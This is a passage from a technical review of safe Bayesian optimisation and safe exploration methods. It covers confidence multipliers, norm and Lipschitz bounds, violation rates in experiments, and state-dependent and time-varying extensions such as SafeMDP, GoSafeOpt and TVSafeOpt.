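With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, each term is 100,000. If the learner must compete with policies ten times closer to the limit, the second term rises to 10 million. No algorithm can avoid this growth, even in a simulator, where unsafe samples do no harm.

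Conservative requirements limit a learner's total loss instead of the risk of each query. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies a bandit problem in which rewards may change arbitrarily. The learner's expected total reward must never fall more than a nearly constant amount below that of a trusted baseline, which picks every option with probability at least p.

Müller and colleagues proved earlier that this requirement forces a worst-case regret of order √(T/p). Hu and colleagues' algorithm matches that rate up to logarithmic factors. Without the requirement, the best rate for A options is √(AT). For 100 options, the requirement therefore raises regret by a factor of about 3 when p = 0.001, but adds almost nothing when the baseline chooses all options equally often.

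A learner that stays close to its baseline incurs extra regret because it rarely tries the options that the baseline neglects. If the baseline always chooses the same option, regret can grow in proportion to T. Delayed feedback increases regret further. Hu and colleagues prove an additional lower bound of order √(D/p), where D is the sum of all delays.

### The open question for general constraints

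In 2022, Usmanova and colleagues knew of no lower bound for safe convex optimisation with unknown constraints and noisy function values, and no general one seems to have appeared by December 2026. Shamir's lower bound of d²/ε² still applies, because hiding the constraints cannot make the problem easier. LB-SGD's upper bound is d²/ε⁶, so the number of queries needed could lie anywhere between the two. For ten inputs (d = 10) and ε = 0.1, that is between 10,000 and 100 million queries, ignoring constants.

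Better feedback removes most of this gap. In *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback*, Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2024) let the learner see the exact values of the objective and the constraint at d + 1 points in each round. If the constraint is smooth and strongly convex, their algorithm never violates it and has regret of order d√T. For a fixed objective, that corresponds to about d²/ε² rounds and d³/ε² queries, or 100,000 queries in the same example. So when the values are exact, an algorithm can keep every query safe while the number of queries grows only as 1/ε². It is still unknown whether noise makes faster growth unavoidable when there are several unknown constraints.

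## Do the safety guarantees hold in practice?

The discussion so far has assumed that every certificate is correct. A certificate can be wrong because the software uses narrower bounds than the theorem requires, or because the theorem's assumptions are false for the real function. Both problems affect SafeOpt and the methods derived from it. Their implementations replace the theorem's confidence multiplier with a small constant. A valid multiplier depends on the RKHS norm of the unknown function, which engineers cannot reliably determine.

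### The multiplier in the theorem and the multiplier in the code

In SafeOpt's original theorem, β² = 2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ). With an information limit of γ = 10, round t = 100 and a permitted failure probability of δ = 0.05, ln(t/δ) = ln 2,000 = 7.6, so the second term is about 1.32 million and β is about 1,148. A norm bound of B = 10 adds only 200 to β², which barely changes β.

Implementations use far smaller multipliers. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for their drone, GoSafe uses 3, and its successor GoSafeOpt uses 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation before their own that used a theoretically valid value. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that this is because the original formula has very large constants and the 2017 formula by Chowdhury and Gopalan can be difficult to evaluate, since it still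 contains γ.

A formula that avoids both problems follows from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, published in 2012:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

K is the table of kernel values between the measured inputs, λ is the noise variance in the Gaussian-process model, and R describes the size of the actual noise. The learner can compute everything except B and R from the inputs it has queried. The table compares the rules for R² = λ = 0.01, B = 10 and measurements whose information is 10, so the logarithm of the determinant is 20. The last column gives the number of repeated measurements needed to certify a point whose slack is 1, with the multiplier held fixed.

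| Rule | Multiplier | Measurements needed at one point |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt's original formula | 1,148 | about 13,200 |
| Formula from the 2012 thesis | 15.1 | 3 |
| Constant used for the drone | 2 | 1 |

The newer formula is practical, but its value is always larger than B. This is unavoidable far from the data. With a kernel of height 1, a function with norm 10 can reach 10 or −10 there, while the model predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so a multiplier of 2 covers only values between −2 and 2.

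### How often the constant fails

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bounds without an optimiser. They generated 100 random functions of one input, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. They fitted a Gaussian process to each data set, using the correct kernel and noise level, and checked whether the function stayed within two predicted standard deviations of the predicted mean everywhere.

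On average, the function left this band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the 4,454 that would result if each function left the band in either every data set or none. So the constant works well for some functions and almost never for others, and a user can't tell in advance which kind they have.

A function that leaves the band does not always cause harm, because it may rise above the upper bound or leave the band at a point the learner would never try. The researchers therefore also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10. They gave it a slightly conservative Lipschitz constant, 1.1 times the steepest slope they found on a fine grid. They compared SafeOpt using the constant multiplier with Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for SafeOpt using the valid formula, and set the permitted failure probability to 1%.

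| Multiplier | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, norm set to 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, correct norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, norm set to 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

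Final performance is the recommended point's value as a share of the distance from the safety threshold to the maximum.

The most striking figures, 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 with the constant and 1,338 with the norm set too low, come from a single function that the researchers selected because it produced many violations. They are worst cases, not typical rates. The worst case is still the right test of the theorem, which bounds the failure probability at 1% for every function that meets its assumptions. With the norm set too low, the failure rate averaged over functions is 0.859%, which appears to satisfy the bound, but the rate on the worst function is 13.4%, about thirteen times the permitted level.

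Using the correct norm removed the violations, but it also prevented almost a third of the runs from starting and lowered final performance by about six percentage points compared with the constant.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that finding a good constant by experiment would change the problem, because hard safety applies from the first query and so does not allow a tuning phase. They conclude from their results and SafeOpt's successes in applications that such algorithms behave cautiously in practice but do not ensure hard safety.

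### Why the norm is so hard to know

An upper limit on the norm constrains the whole function, including places where nobody has measured it. Any finite set of exact measurements gives only a lower bound, since the function could have a narrow bump between two measured points. There are several other mathematical descriptions of the norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy that counts rapid variation heavily. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these descriptions and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound.

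The norm also depends on the kernel. Suppose the function is a single bump of height 1, shaped like a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 0.1. The norm is 1 if the model's length-scale is also 0.1, and 1.9 if the model's length-scale is 0.14. The norm is infinite once the model's length-scale reaches about 0.1414, so an engineer who estimates the length-scale as 0.15 cannot choose a valid finite bound.

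With other kernels, a wrong length-scale does less damage, but it still invalidates a norm bound. Fiedler and colleagues tested this with the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions. They made the model's length-scale four times too long, which can raise the norm of a function up to eightfold, and kept the norm bound at 10. They report that Real-β-SafeOpt then violated safety in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. Both figures are far above the permitted 1%, but one of them must be wrong, because the worst function's rate cannot be lower than the average.

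Users often make this problem worse by re-estimating the length-scale during the run, because the bound on the norm would then have to change with every new estimate.

#### What happens when the user guesses

A user who can't calculate the norm might choose a very high value to be safe. The table shows the effect in the earlier example (one measurement with value 1, noise variance 0.01 and length-scale 1) for a permitted failure probability of 1%.

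| Assumed norm | Multiplier | Lower bound at the measured point | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 13.7 | −0.37 | none |

With an assumed norm of 10, even the measured point fails the test. The learner can repeat the measurement to reduce its uncertainty, but every later step will also be short. On a grid, the learner can't certify a new point if the certified distance is shorter than the spacing between points. This is why 68% of the runs with a norm of 20 never got started.

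A low guess makes the intervals too narrow, so the true function can lie below the lower bound and the learner can certify unsafe points. More data may eventually correct the prediction, but the machine may already have broken by then. There is no obvious compromise either, because without a numerical estimate nobody knows whether a guess of 10 is cautious or too low.

### LoSBO: certificates without a Gaussian process

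Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, or LoSBO, keeps SafeOpt's rule for choosing queries but takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. Fiedler and colleagues use the same certificate here as in LoS-GP-UCB. With a Lipschitz constant L and a noise limit E, a measurement y at x_t certifies every x with

y − E − L‖x − x_t‖ ≥ 0.

The proof takes one line. If e is the measurement error, so that y = q(x_t) + e, then

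q(x) ≥ q(x_t) − L‖x − x_t‖ = y − e − L‖x − x_t‖ ≥ y − E − L‖x − x_t‖ ≥ 0.

This argument does not depend on the Gaussian process. A bad model can therefore only make the search inefficient, and the user can change the multiplier even during a run.

The proof also works under weaker assumptions. The noise limit may vary between inputs, and the learner can subtract any known function of distance that limits how far q can fall, not just L‖x − x_t‖.

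If E equals the largest possible error, the learner may query a safe point with almost no slack and get a negative reading, which could trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore set E to twice that error in their tests. Every newly certified point then has a slack at least as large as the largest possible error, so no reading there can be negative. They leave the choice of E to the user.

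#### What LoSBO gives up

SafeOpt's proof that the certified set keeps growing doesn't apply to LoSBO. The proof assumes that a narrow confidence interval at a point is enough to certify its neighbours, but in LoSBO the model's interval at a point can be narrow while the certified region around it stays small.

For example, suppose a point has a slack of 0.4 and E is 0.5. A measurement there certifies neighbours only if its error is above 0.1. If the first few errors are all below that, no new points are certified. As the Gaussian process averages the readings, its interval narrows, so the selection rule picks a different point to measure. A SafeOpt certificate would have benefited from the averaging, but LoSBO applies its test to each measurement separately. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can get stuck in some cases, though they did not see this happen in their tests.

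In the comparison above, LoSBO with a multiplier of 2 had no violations, and only 0.018% of its runs never got started. Its final performance was 90.90%, higher than that of any version of SafeOpt. However, the noise in these tests was small, and the researchers calculated L from the true function. The tests therefore show only how well LoSBO works when the user knows L almost exactly. If L is too low, LoSBO can query unsafe points, just as SafeOpt can.

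### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but replaces the user's guess with an estimate that changes as data arrive. The obvious estimate, the norm of the Gaussian process's predicted mean, tends to be too low because the predicted mean is smoother than the true function. This estimate approaches the true norm only when measurements are dense.

PACSBO therefore first predicts the true norm with a neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms. The network's inputs are the norm of the predicted mean and a measure of how densely the learner has sampled. To check the prediction, the algorithm generates thousands of random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise but vary freely elsewhere. It accepts a prediction that is at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin for sampling error. The margin comes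 from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can be from its expected value. If the prediction is still too low with the maximum number of random functions, the algorithm multiplies it by a user-chosen safety factor and checks again.

For a test function with norm 1, the smallest acceptable value was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The estimate is therefore most conservative when there are few measurements.

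The theorem assumes that the random functions have, on average, a norm at least as high as the true function's. Whether this holds depends on how the user generates them, in particular on how large their bumps are allowed to be. The assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the bumps are too small. The paper also does not prove that the complete algorithm is safe.

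#### A proof of safety, and what it assumes

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) supplies this missing proof by using the ranking of the random norms instead of their average. If the true norm is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of 1,000 random functions, it is unlikely to be higher than nearly all of them. With the paper's settings, the algorithm can discard about the 78 highest norms and use the next one as its bound. With 99% confidence over the draw of the random functions, this bound is then at least as high as the true norm with a probability of at least 90%.

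The norm bound holds with a probability of 90%, and the confidence intervals may also fail with a probability of 1%, so safety is guaranteed with a probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. That would allow more violations than the constant multiplier caused on average in Fiedler and colleagues' tests. A user can reduce the norm bound's failure probability to 1% with the same 1,000 functions, but the bound is then close to the highest norm among them, and exploration slows down.

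In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low only twice, which is much better than the theorem requires. But the test functions were similar to the random functions that the method uses for comparison, since both were made by adding up many randomly placed bumps. There is no guarantee that the function describing a real machine would be as similar.

The assumption that the true norm comes from the same distribution is therefore the weak point. The function in a real problem is fixed, and nobody can draw more functions from whatever process produced it. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect imposes a prior belief on the function. Instead of guessing the norm, the user has to guess how to generate suitable random functions. This is still an improvement because measurements can correct part of the guess, whereas SafeOpt keeps the same norm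 for the whole run.

The 2025 method also estimates separate norms for small cubes around the measured points. A function is often much smoother where it is safe than where it is unsafe, so one norm for the whole domain can be needlessly high. The cubes also allow a finer grid near the data. However, the safety result covers only one cube at a time, and the paper does not add up the failure probabilities of all the cubes in a run.

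On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt failed to find the maximum when given a norm of 25 and made unsafe queries when given a norm of 1. The new method stayed safe and found the maximum. It also stayed safe while improving controllers for six simulated machines with one to eight adjustable inputs. On these tasks, SafeOpt often violated safety when given a low norm, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when given a high one.

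#### Learning from earlier tasks or from sampled functions

If an engineer has already tuned several similar machines, data from those machines can help choose the model. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss and colleagues (2022) learn the Gaussian process's starting assumptions from such data. They check how often the model's intervals contain measured values from the earlier tasks and, among the models that pass, prefer one with narrow intervals. This replaces a guess about an abstract norm with a check on real data, but the intervals are reliable for the new machine only if it resembles the old ones.

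Sampled functions can also provide an uncertainty band without a norm bound. Suppose we draw 99 random functions that agree with the measurements and compute, for each, the smallest multiplier whose band contains it. If the true function comes from the same distribution, it has at most a 1% chance of needing a larger multiplier than all 99. The band still depends on the same assumption about where the true function comes from.

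### When the noise model is wrong

Even with a valid norm bound, the safety guarantee may not hold if the noise is larger or more erratic than the formula assumes. The usual formula requires sub-Gaussian noise of a known size, which excludes the occasional very large errors of some radar and laser sensors.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* instead assumes that the algorithm can draw samples from the noise distribution. In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of simulated errors and uses the largest as the limit on that round's measurement error. The batch must grow, though only slowly, for the limits to remain reliable over the whole run. For one function, with the paper's settings, it grows from 71 draws in the first round to 158 in the hundredth.

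If ē_t is the limit in round t and λ the noise variance in the model, the resulting multiplier is at most

β = B + √((ē₁² + … + ē_t²)/λ).

This formula allows for the worst case, in which all the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. With error limits of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the second term is about 5 after 25 measurements and 10 after 100. Because this term grows like √t, the condition that guarantees the search will stop is hard to meet unless the noise is small compared with the required accuracy. The method still needs the norm bound B.

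In a simulated example with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the input, the method stayed safe while an ordinary safe optimiser made unsafe queries. However, the comparison was uneven because the ordinary method used a noise level of 0.00001, while the scale of the actual noise was a fifth of the input's value, or 0.1 at an input of 0.5. The test shows that badly underestimating the noise is dangerous, but it doesn't show how much of the danger came from the heavy tails.

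When the noise is Gaussian, *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) derives a tighter error bound, which lets the learner certify a larger region as safe from the same data.

### Is a Lipschitz constant easier to know than a norm?

The case for LoSBO depends on whether engineers can obtain a Lipschitz constant in practice. Fiedler and colleagues argue that the constant has a plain meaning, the fastest rate at which a quantity can change, and that engineers can get it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Control engineers have long worked with such limits. Tokmak and colleagues reply that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are both unknown in practice, and that estimating the Lipschitz constant is about as difficult as estimating a norm.

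Part of the disagreement is about where the bound should come from. Tokmak and colleagues are right that data alone cannot determine either the Lipschitz constant L or the RKHS norm. The steepest slope between two measured points is only a lower bound on L, and a finite data set gives only a lower bound on the norm for the same reason. Fiedler and colleagues are thinking of knowledge from outside the data, where the Lipschitz constant has a clear advantage. For example, a heater's maximum power limits how quickly a tank can warm up, but no comparable fact about a heater determines an RKHS norm.

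Assuming a bound B on the function's RKHS norm is stronger than assuming a Lipschitz constant L. The norm bound implies a Lipschitz constant, which is B/ℓ for the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale ℓ. The converse fails, because a function with a modest slope can have an infinite norm. So L can't be harder to know than B, at least for a user who trusts the kernel.

But a valid L may be too large to be useful. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. If the state starts at 1, after 1,000 steps it is about 0.00004 for a = 0.99 and about 21,000 for a = 1.01. Suppose safety requires a final state of at most 1, so q(a) = 1 − a^1000. The slope of q then has magnitude 1,000 at the safety boundary, a = 1, and about 21 million at a = 1.01. If L is set to the larger figure, a learner can take only tiny steps.

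For the certificate to hold, an engineer only needs to know how fast q can change in the safe region, where the machine behaves normally and physical knowledge is most reliable. If q is continuous and its slope is at most L wherever q ≥ 0, then q can't fall from a slack of 0.5 to zero in a distance shorter than 0.5/L, however steep it is where q < 0. In the example, this means L = 1,000 is enough and the larger figure isn't needed. The local norms of Tokmak and colleagues use the same difference between safe and unsafe regions.

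The noise bound E is a weaker point of LoSBO, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. A user can still get a guarantee that holds with high probability by choosing E large enough. Only errors that make a point look safer than it is can cause harm. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, such an error exceeds 0.4 about once in 32,000 measurements, and the chance of at least one in 100 measurements is about 0.3%. However, setting E to 0.4 shrinks each certificate by 0.4/L, so points with a slack well below 0.4 rarely certify anything.

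LoSBO's assumptions are easier to check for a machine with well-understood physics and small measurement errors. If the measurements are very noisy, or the rate at which q changes is unknown, a norm estimated from data may be the better choice, but the resulting guarantee is only as reliable as the random functions it is based on.

### Methods that accept some violations

Some methods avoid assumptions about q but no longer guarantee zero violations. Online conformal prediction, for example, adjusts the confidence multiplier as results come in. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) applies it to safe search, aiming to keep the share of unsafe queries below a chosen rate α, whatever the safety function looks like.

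In a simple version of the rule, the multiplier changes after each query by

β_{t+1} = β_t + η(v_t − α),

where v_t is 1 if the query was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 2, each violation raises the multiplier by 1.8 and each safe query lowers it by 0.2. If the multiplier reaches a preset ceiling, the learner returns to a seed point that it knows to be safe.

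Adding up the changes over T queries gives

number of violations = αT + (β_{T+1} − β₁)/η.

The multiplier can't rise far above the ceiling, so the last term is limited. If the multiplier starts at 2 and the ceiling is 6, it never exceeds 7.8, and the last term is at most 2.9. The learner therefore makes at most 12 unsafe queries out of 100 and at most 102 out of 1,000. The argument doesn't use a kernel, a norm or a Lipschitz constant. It holds only if the learner recognises every violation, so noisy measurements need an extra allowance.

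The rule can't provide hard safety, because only an unsafe query reveals that the multiplier is too low. Even with α = 0, it could make two violations in this example before returning permanently to the seed point. It also counts a slight overshoot and a destroyed machine as equal violations. A target violation rate makes sense for a mobile network, where occasional poor coverage is acceptable, but not for treating a patient.

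A failure budget limits the number of violations rather than their rate. In *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (2020), Marco and colleagues vary the risk the search may take according to how many failures it has left. Unused failures have no value once the search ends, so a simple rule would be to divide the remaining failures by the remaining queries. With 3 failures allowed in 30 queries, the search could accept a 10% risk of failure at first, and 30% if it had not failed after 20 queries.

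Such a learner also has to make use of its failures. A robot that falls over halfway through a trial often produces no meaningful score, so there is no value of q to add to the model. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco et al., 2021) addresses this with a Gaussian-process model that combines measured values from successful trials with the fact that other trials failed. The model can also estimate the failure threshold when the user doesn't know it. Crashes therefore help to locate the boundary, whereas a learner under hard safety must locate it using only safe trials.

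## What changes when the system has a state or drifts over time?

So far, we have assumed that the learner can go straight from any certified input to any other, and that a safe input stays safe. The first assumption fails for a rover on a hillside, which has to drive to each place it measures. Every place on the way must be safe too, and a wrong turn can leave the rover with no safe way out. The second fails for a compressor that wears out, because settings that were safe last month may be dangerous now.

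### Safe states that are traps

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) describe the rover's world as a finite set of states, a set of actions in each state, and a rule that gives the one state each action leads to. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, is given this rule but not the safety function q(s).

Let S be the set of states certified so far. A new state s can join it only under three conditions:

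1. Safety: s passes SafeOpt's one-step Lipschitz test from some state in S.
2. Reachability: a single action leads from some state in S to s.
3. Returnability: some sequence of actions leads from s back into S, and every state on the way meets the safety condition.

Suppose the rover has certified two places on a plateau, A and B. From B it can drive down to C, the flat floor of a crater. C is well within the safety limit, but the only way out crosses D, where the rover would tip over. A rover that enters C must therefore either stay there for good or take an unsafe step. If a gentle ramp, E, also led from C back to A, the rover could enter C once it had certified E, even before visiting E.

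In each round, SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest interval, sends the rover there by the shortest path through certified states, and measures q. Such a path always exists if every seed state can be reached from every other. Under SafeOpt's assumptions, every state along the route is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, including those where the rover takes no measurement. The algorithm also certifies every state it could safely reach and return from, and the bound on the number of measurements this takes has the same form as SafeOpt's. There is no objective f because the aim is only to map the safe region.

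Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation with real height data from Mars, on an area of 120 by 70 metres. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the researchers set the limit at 25. It could drive down slopes that it couldn't climb back up, so it could get stuck in a crater in one corner. Each learner ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move.

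| Learner | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| Without returnability | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Without the safety condition | Crossed the crater's edge and later attempted an unsafe move |
| Without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

The comparison shows why the learner needs both safety and returnability, but it is weak evidence for the theorem. The experiment used a small constant instead of the proven confidence multiplier. Getting both safety and good exploration on a one-metre grid also required tuning the model, which a real rover couldn't do by trial and error.

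### When actions have random outcomes

A rover on sand may skid and end up beside its target. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the conditions to this case. The learner knows the probability of each outcome but, as before, does not know q.

Let I be the set of states that pass the safety test. The learner first keeps the states in I from which it might get back to S by actions that never risk leaving I. A skid could still take the rover to a state in I that has no way back, so the learner removes all such states, repeats the test with the smaller set, and continues until nothing changes. From every remaining state, some action offers a chance of progress towards S, and all its possible outcomes are also in the remaining set. The rover then eventually returns to S with probability 1, although there is no fixed limit on how long it takes. If each attempt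 succeeds with probability 0.35 and the rover can always try again after a failure, the chance of still being outside S after ten attempts is about 1.3%.

When the learner aims for a new state, every state where it might land, not just the target, must be safe, and the learner must be able to return from it.

Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials in eight simulated landscapes, where the robot moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally to one side. Their method reached the goal every time without a violation. A version of GoOSE that ignored the randomness reached it in 35% of trials and violated the safety limit in the other 65%. With no violations in 80 trials, the true violation rate of Shinde and colleagues' method could still be as high as about 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

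The results were weaker when positions could vary continuously. Returnability is hard to compute in that setting, so the method left it out and checked only whether the likely landing area was safe. Over 425 runs, the method reached the goal in 70%, violated the limit in 6.8%, and did neither in the remaining 23%. The version that ignored randomness reached the goal in 42% and violated the limit in 50%. Lowering the confidence multiplier whenever the robot got stuck raised the method's success rate to 88% and its violation rate to 9.9%.

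### Rescuing a trial before it fails

Because a trial takes time, the learner can also change controllers partway through. GoSafe (Baumann and colleagues) switches from an uncertified controller to a backup before any harm occurs, so it can reach safe regions that SafeOpt can't. To learn which backup is safe from which state, it explores states and controller settings together, which becomes impractical with more than about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) gets the backups from ordinary trials instead. If a controller is safe from the usual starting state and takes the system through state s, it is also safe when started from s. Each safe trial therefore supplies a backup for every state recorded along the way.

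GoSafeOpt alternates between two stages. In the local stage, it runs SafeOpt and stores the states it visits. In the global stage, it tries the most uncertain controller outside the certified set. Let l be the lower bound on a stored controller's slack, s_b a state that this controller passed through, L_s a Lipschitz constant for changes in the state, and Ξ the furthest the state can move between two measurements. The trial may continue as long as at least one stored pair satisfies

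l ≥ L_s(‖s − s_b‖ + Ξ).

Otherwise, GoSafeOpt switches to the backup with the most remaining slack, l − L_s‖s − s_b‖.

For example, let l = 0.5, L_s = 2 and Ξ = 0.05. The trial may continue while the state is within 0.2 of s_b. If the state was within 0.2 at the last measurement, it is at most 0.25 away at the next one. The backup still has a slack of at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0 there, so the switch comes in time. If the trial ends without a switch, the new controller is safe and the local stage can start again from there.

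#### What the rescue requires

This method needs several assumptions beyond SafeOpt's:

- The learner measures the full state at regular intervals and knows Ξ. Noisy state measurements require a larger allowance.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the controller, and every trial starts from the same known state.
- Safety depends on the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance to a wall. A limit on total energy use would not work, because two controllers that each stay within the budget can exceed it when one takes over from the other halfway.

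Under these assumptions, all trials are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. GoSafeOpt also comes within ε of the best safe controller if it eventually certifies some point from which local search can reach that controller. This condition matters because GoSafeOpt interrupts any trial that moves too far from the stored states. It can therefore jump across an unsafe gap between controller settings only if the new controller keeps the machine near those states.

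#### Tests on a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues first simulated a robot arm with six state variables and two controller settings. Over 20 runs of 200 trials, GoSafeOpt found a separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best value from a grid search, while SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting controller. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe. The few unsafe trials occurred in the local stage, so the rescue mechanism did not cause them. In a second simulated task, a constrained optimiser that permits violations performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe evaluations, while GoSafeOpt made none.

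The real arm had to follow a path close to a wall. The learner adjusted the arm's stiffness in three directions, from zero to 1.2 times the manufacturer's values, and checked 100 times per second whether to switch to a backup. In three runs of 50 trials, neither GoSafeOpt nor a particle-swarm version of SafeOpt violated the constraint. GoSafeOpt found the better controller, which also tracked the path more closely than the manufacturer's settings did. The researchers couldn't show that this task has separate safe regions, so the better result may come from bolder exploration within one region. They also chose the model's parameters using a simulator and preliminary safe experiments on the arm.

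### Policies as queries

In reinforcement learning, a learner improves a policy by trial and error. If the policy is a neural network, its parameters can serve as the query x, and each episode gives noisy values of f(x) and q(x). We may know exactly which states are forbidden, such as those beyond the edge of a road. But without an exact model of the vehicle, we don't know which parameters lead there, so q is still unknown.

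Usmanova and colleagues applied LB-SGD, whose short barrier steps need little computation, to a policy-search problem with many parameters. They report that it was effective at minimising constraint violations, which is weaker than reporting none. LB-SGD's safety proof requires smoothness constants for q as a function of the parameters, and these are hard to obtain for a neural network. If q is an average over episodes, a policy with positive slack can still have an unsafe episode.

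#### Checking a policy against many possible worlds

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) learn a model of the system's dynamics and use it to check each policy before trying it. Every policy tried during training must keep its expected total cost per episode below a limit, whereas Lu and Yi's chance-constrained problem required only the final policy to be safe.

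The SBSRL algorithm draws many random versions of the system's dynamics from a Gaussian process and cuts off any parts that contradict the data. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet a slightly stricter cost limit in every version. With enough versions, at least one is probably within a small error ζ of the real system, and the stricter limit allows for this error.

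SBSRL also requires the policy to pass through states where the model is uncertain, so that it explores. Training ends when no safe policy can still do this. The final policy is close to the best of those connected to the initial safe policies by a path of safe policies. Like SafeOpt, SBSRL can therefore miss a better option in a disconnected safe region.

SBSRL needs a lot of initial knowledge from the user: a rough model of the dynamics, a bound B on its error in the RKHS norm, and at least one policy that is safe under every system the bound allows. A simulator or earlier trials can provide the model. Vignola and colleagues say that a method by Wendl and colleagues, also from 2026, likewise assumes a calibrated initial model and safe policies. Their method discourages risky policies by adding a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost.

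The theorem also asks for a very large number of versions. With n state variables and a permitted failure probability δ, it requires at least

ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where φ(ζ) is positive and grows as ζ shrinks. For n = 4 and δ = 5%, this is more than 8,900 versions if B = 2 and almost 200 million if B = 3, even before counting φ. The error ζ must also be tiny. With episodes of 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the cost limit has to be stricter by 200,000ζ.

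Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer versions were enough in practice. On two simulated balancing tasks with five runs each, SBSRL kept to the cost limit in every episode, while a variant that checked only the average model violated it. They also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive around a stack of tyres, using an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. Starting from recorded drives, SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed within the cost limit in all three runs. Here the cost was the energy lost in collisions, so the limit restricted collisions on average but did not forbid each one.

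### Certificates that expire

SafeOpt's certified set never shrinks, which is dangerous if q changes over time. TVSafeOpt, introduced by Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, lets certificates expire. It needs a known limit ρ on how much q can change at any input in one time step. (The paper allows this limit to vary over time.)

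In each round, TVSafeOpt widens the previous interval for q by ρ at both ends and then intersects it with the Gaussian process's new interval. It certifies x′ if some previously certified x satisfies

l(x) − L‖x − x′‖ − ρ ≥ 0.

Suppose the lower bound at a point is 0.5 and ρ = 0.05. Without new information, the bound falls by 0.05 per round. The bound is enough to certify the point for nine more rounds. In the tenth, the point loses its certificate unless a neighbour's bound still certifies it. The learner therefore has to keep measuring just to retain its current safe set.

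The Gaussian process also gives less weight to older data. Its kernel multiplies the usual similarity between inputs by a similarity between times. With a time length-scale of 15 steps, a noise-free measurement from ten steps ago has a correlation of 0.80 with the present value at the same input, so the standard deviation there has grown back to 60% of what it was before any measurement.

If ρ and the other assumptions are correct, every certified input is safe at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, however the problem changes within these limits. But the certified set can become empty, in which case the algorithm stops. Stopping is acceptable for a machine that an operator can switch off, but one that must keep running would need a separate fallback.

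The guarantee on performance is much weaker. It applies only once f and q have stopped changing, and it compares the learner with the best point in the reachable safe set for an accuracy of ε plus the sum of all the drift limits. If q could change by up to 0.01 per step for 100 steps, the drift limits sum to 1, so the comparison excludes any new point that the learner could certify only from a slack of less than 1 + ε.

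In a synthetic test, the safe region was a disc that moved back and forth, so even the starting point was sometimes unsafe. SafeOpt kept classifying that point as safe, while TVSafeOpt removed it from its safe set in time. TVSafeOpt's regret was 77% lower. On a model of a gas-compressor station with changing demand and wear, TVSafeOpt's certified sets still contained some violations, but 74% fewer than SafeOpt's. They also covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's regret was 75% higher.

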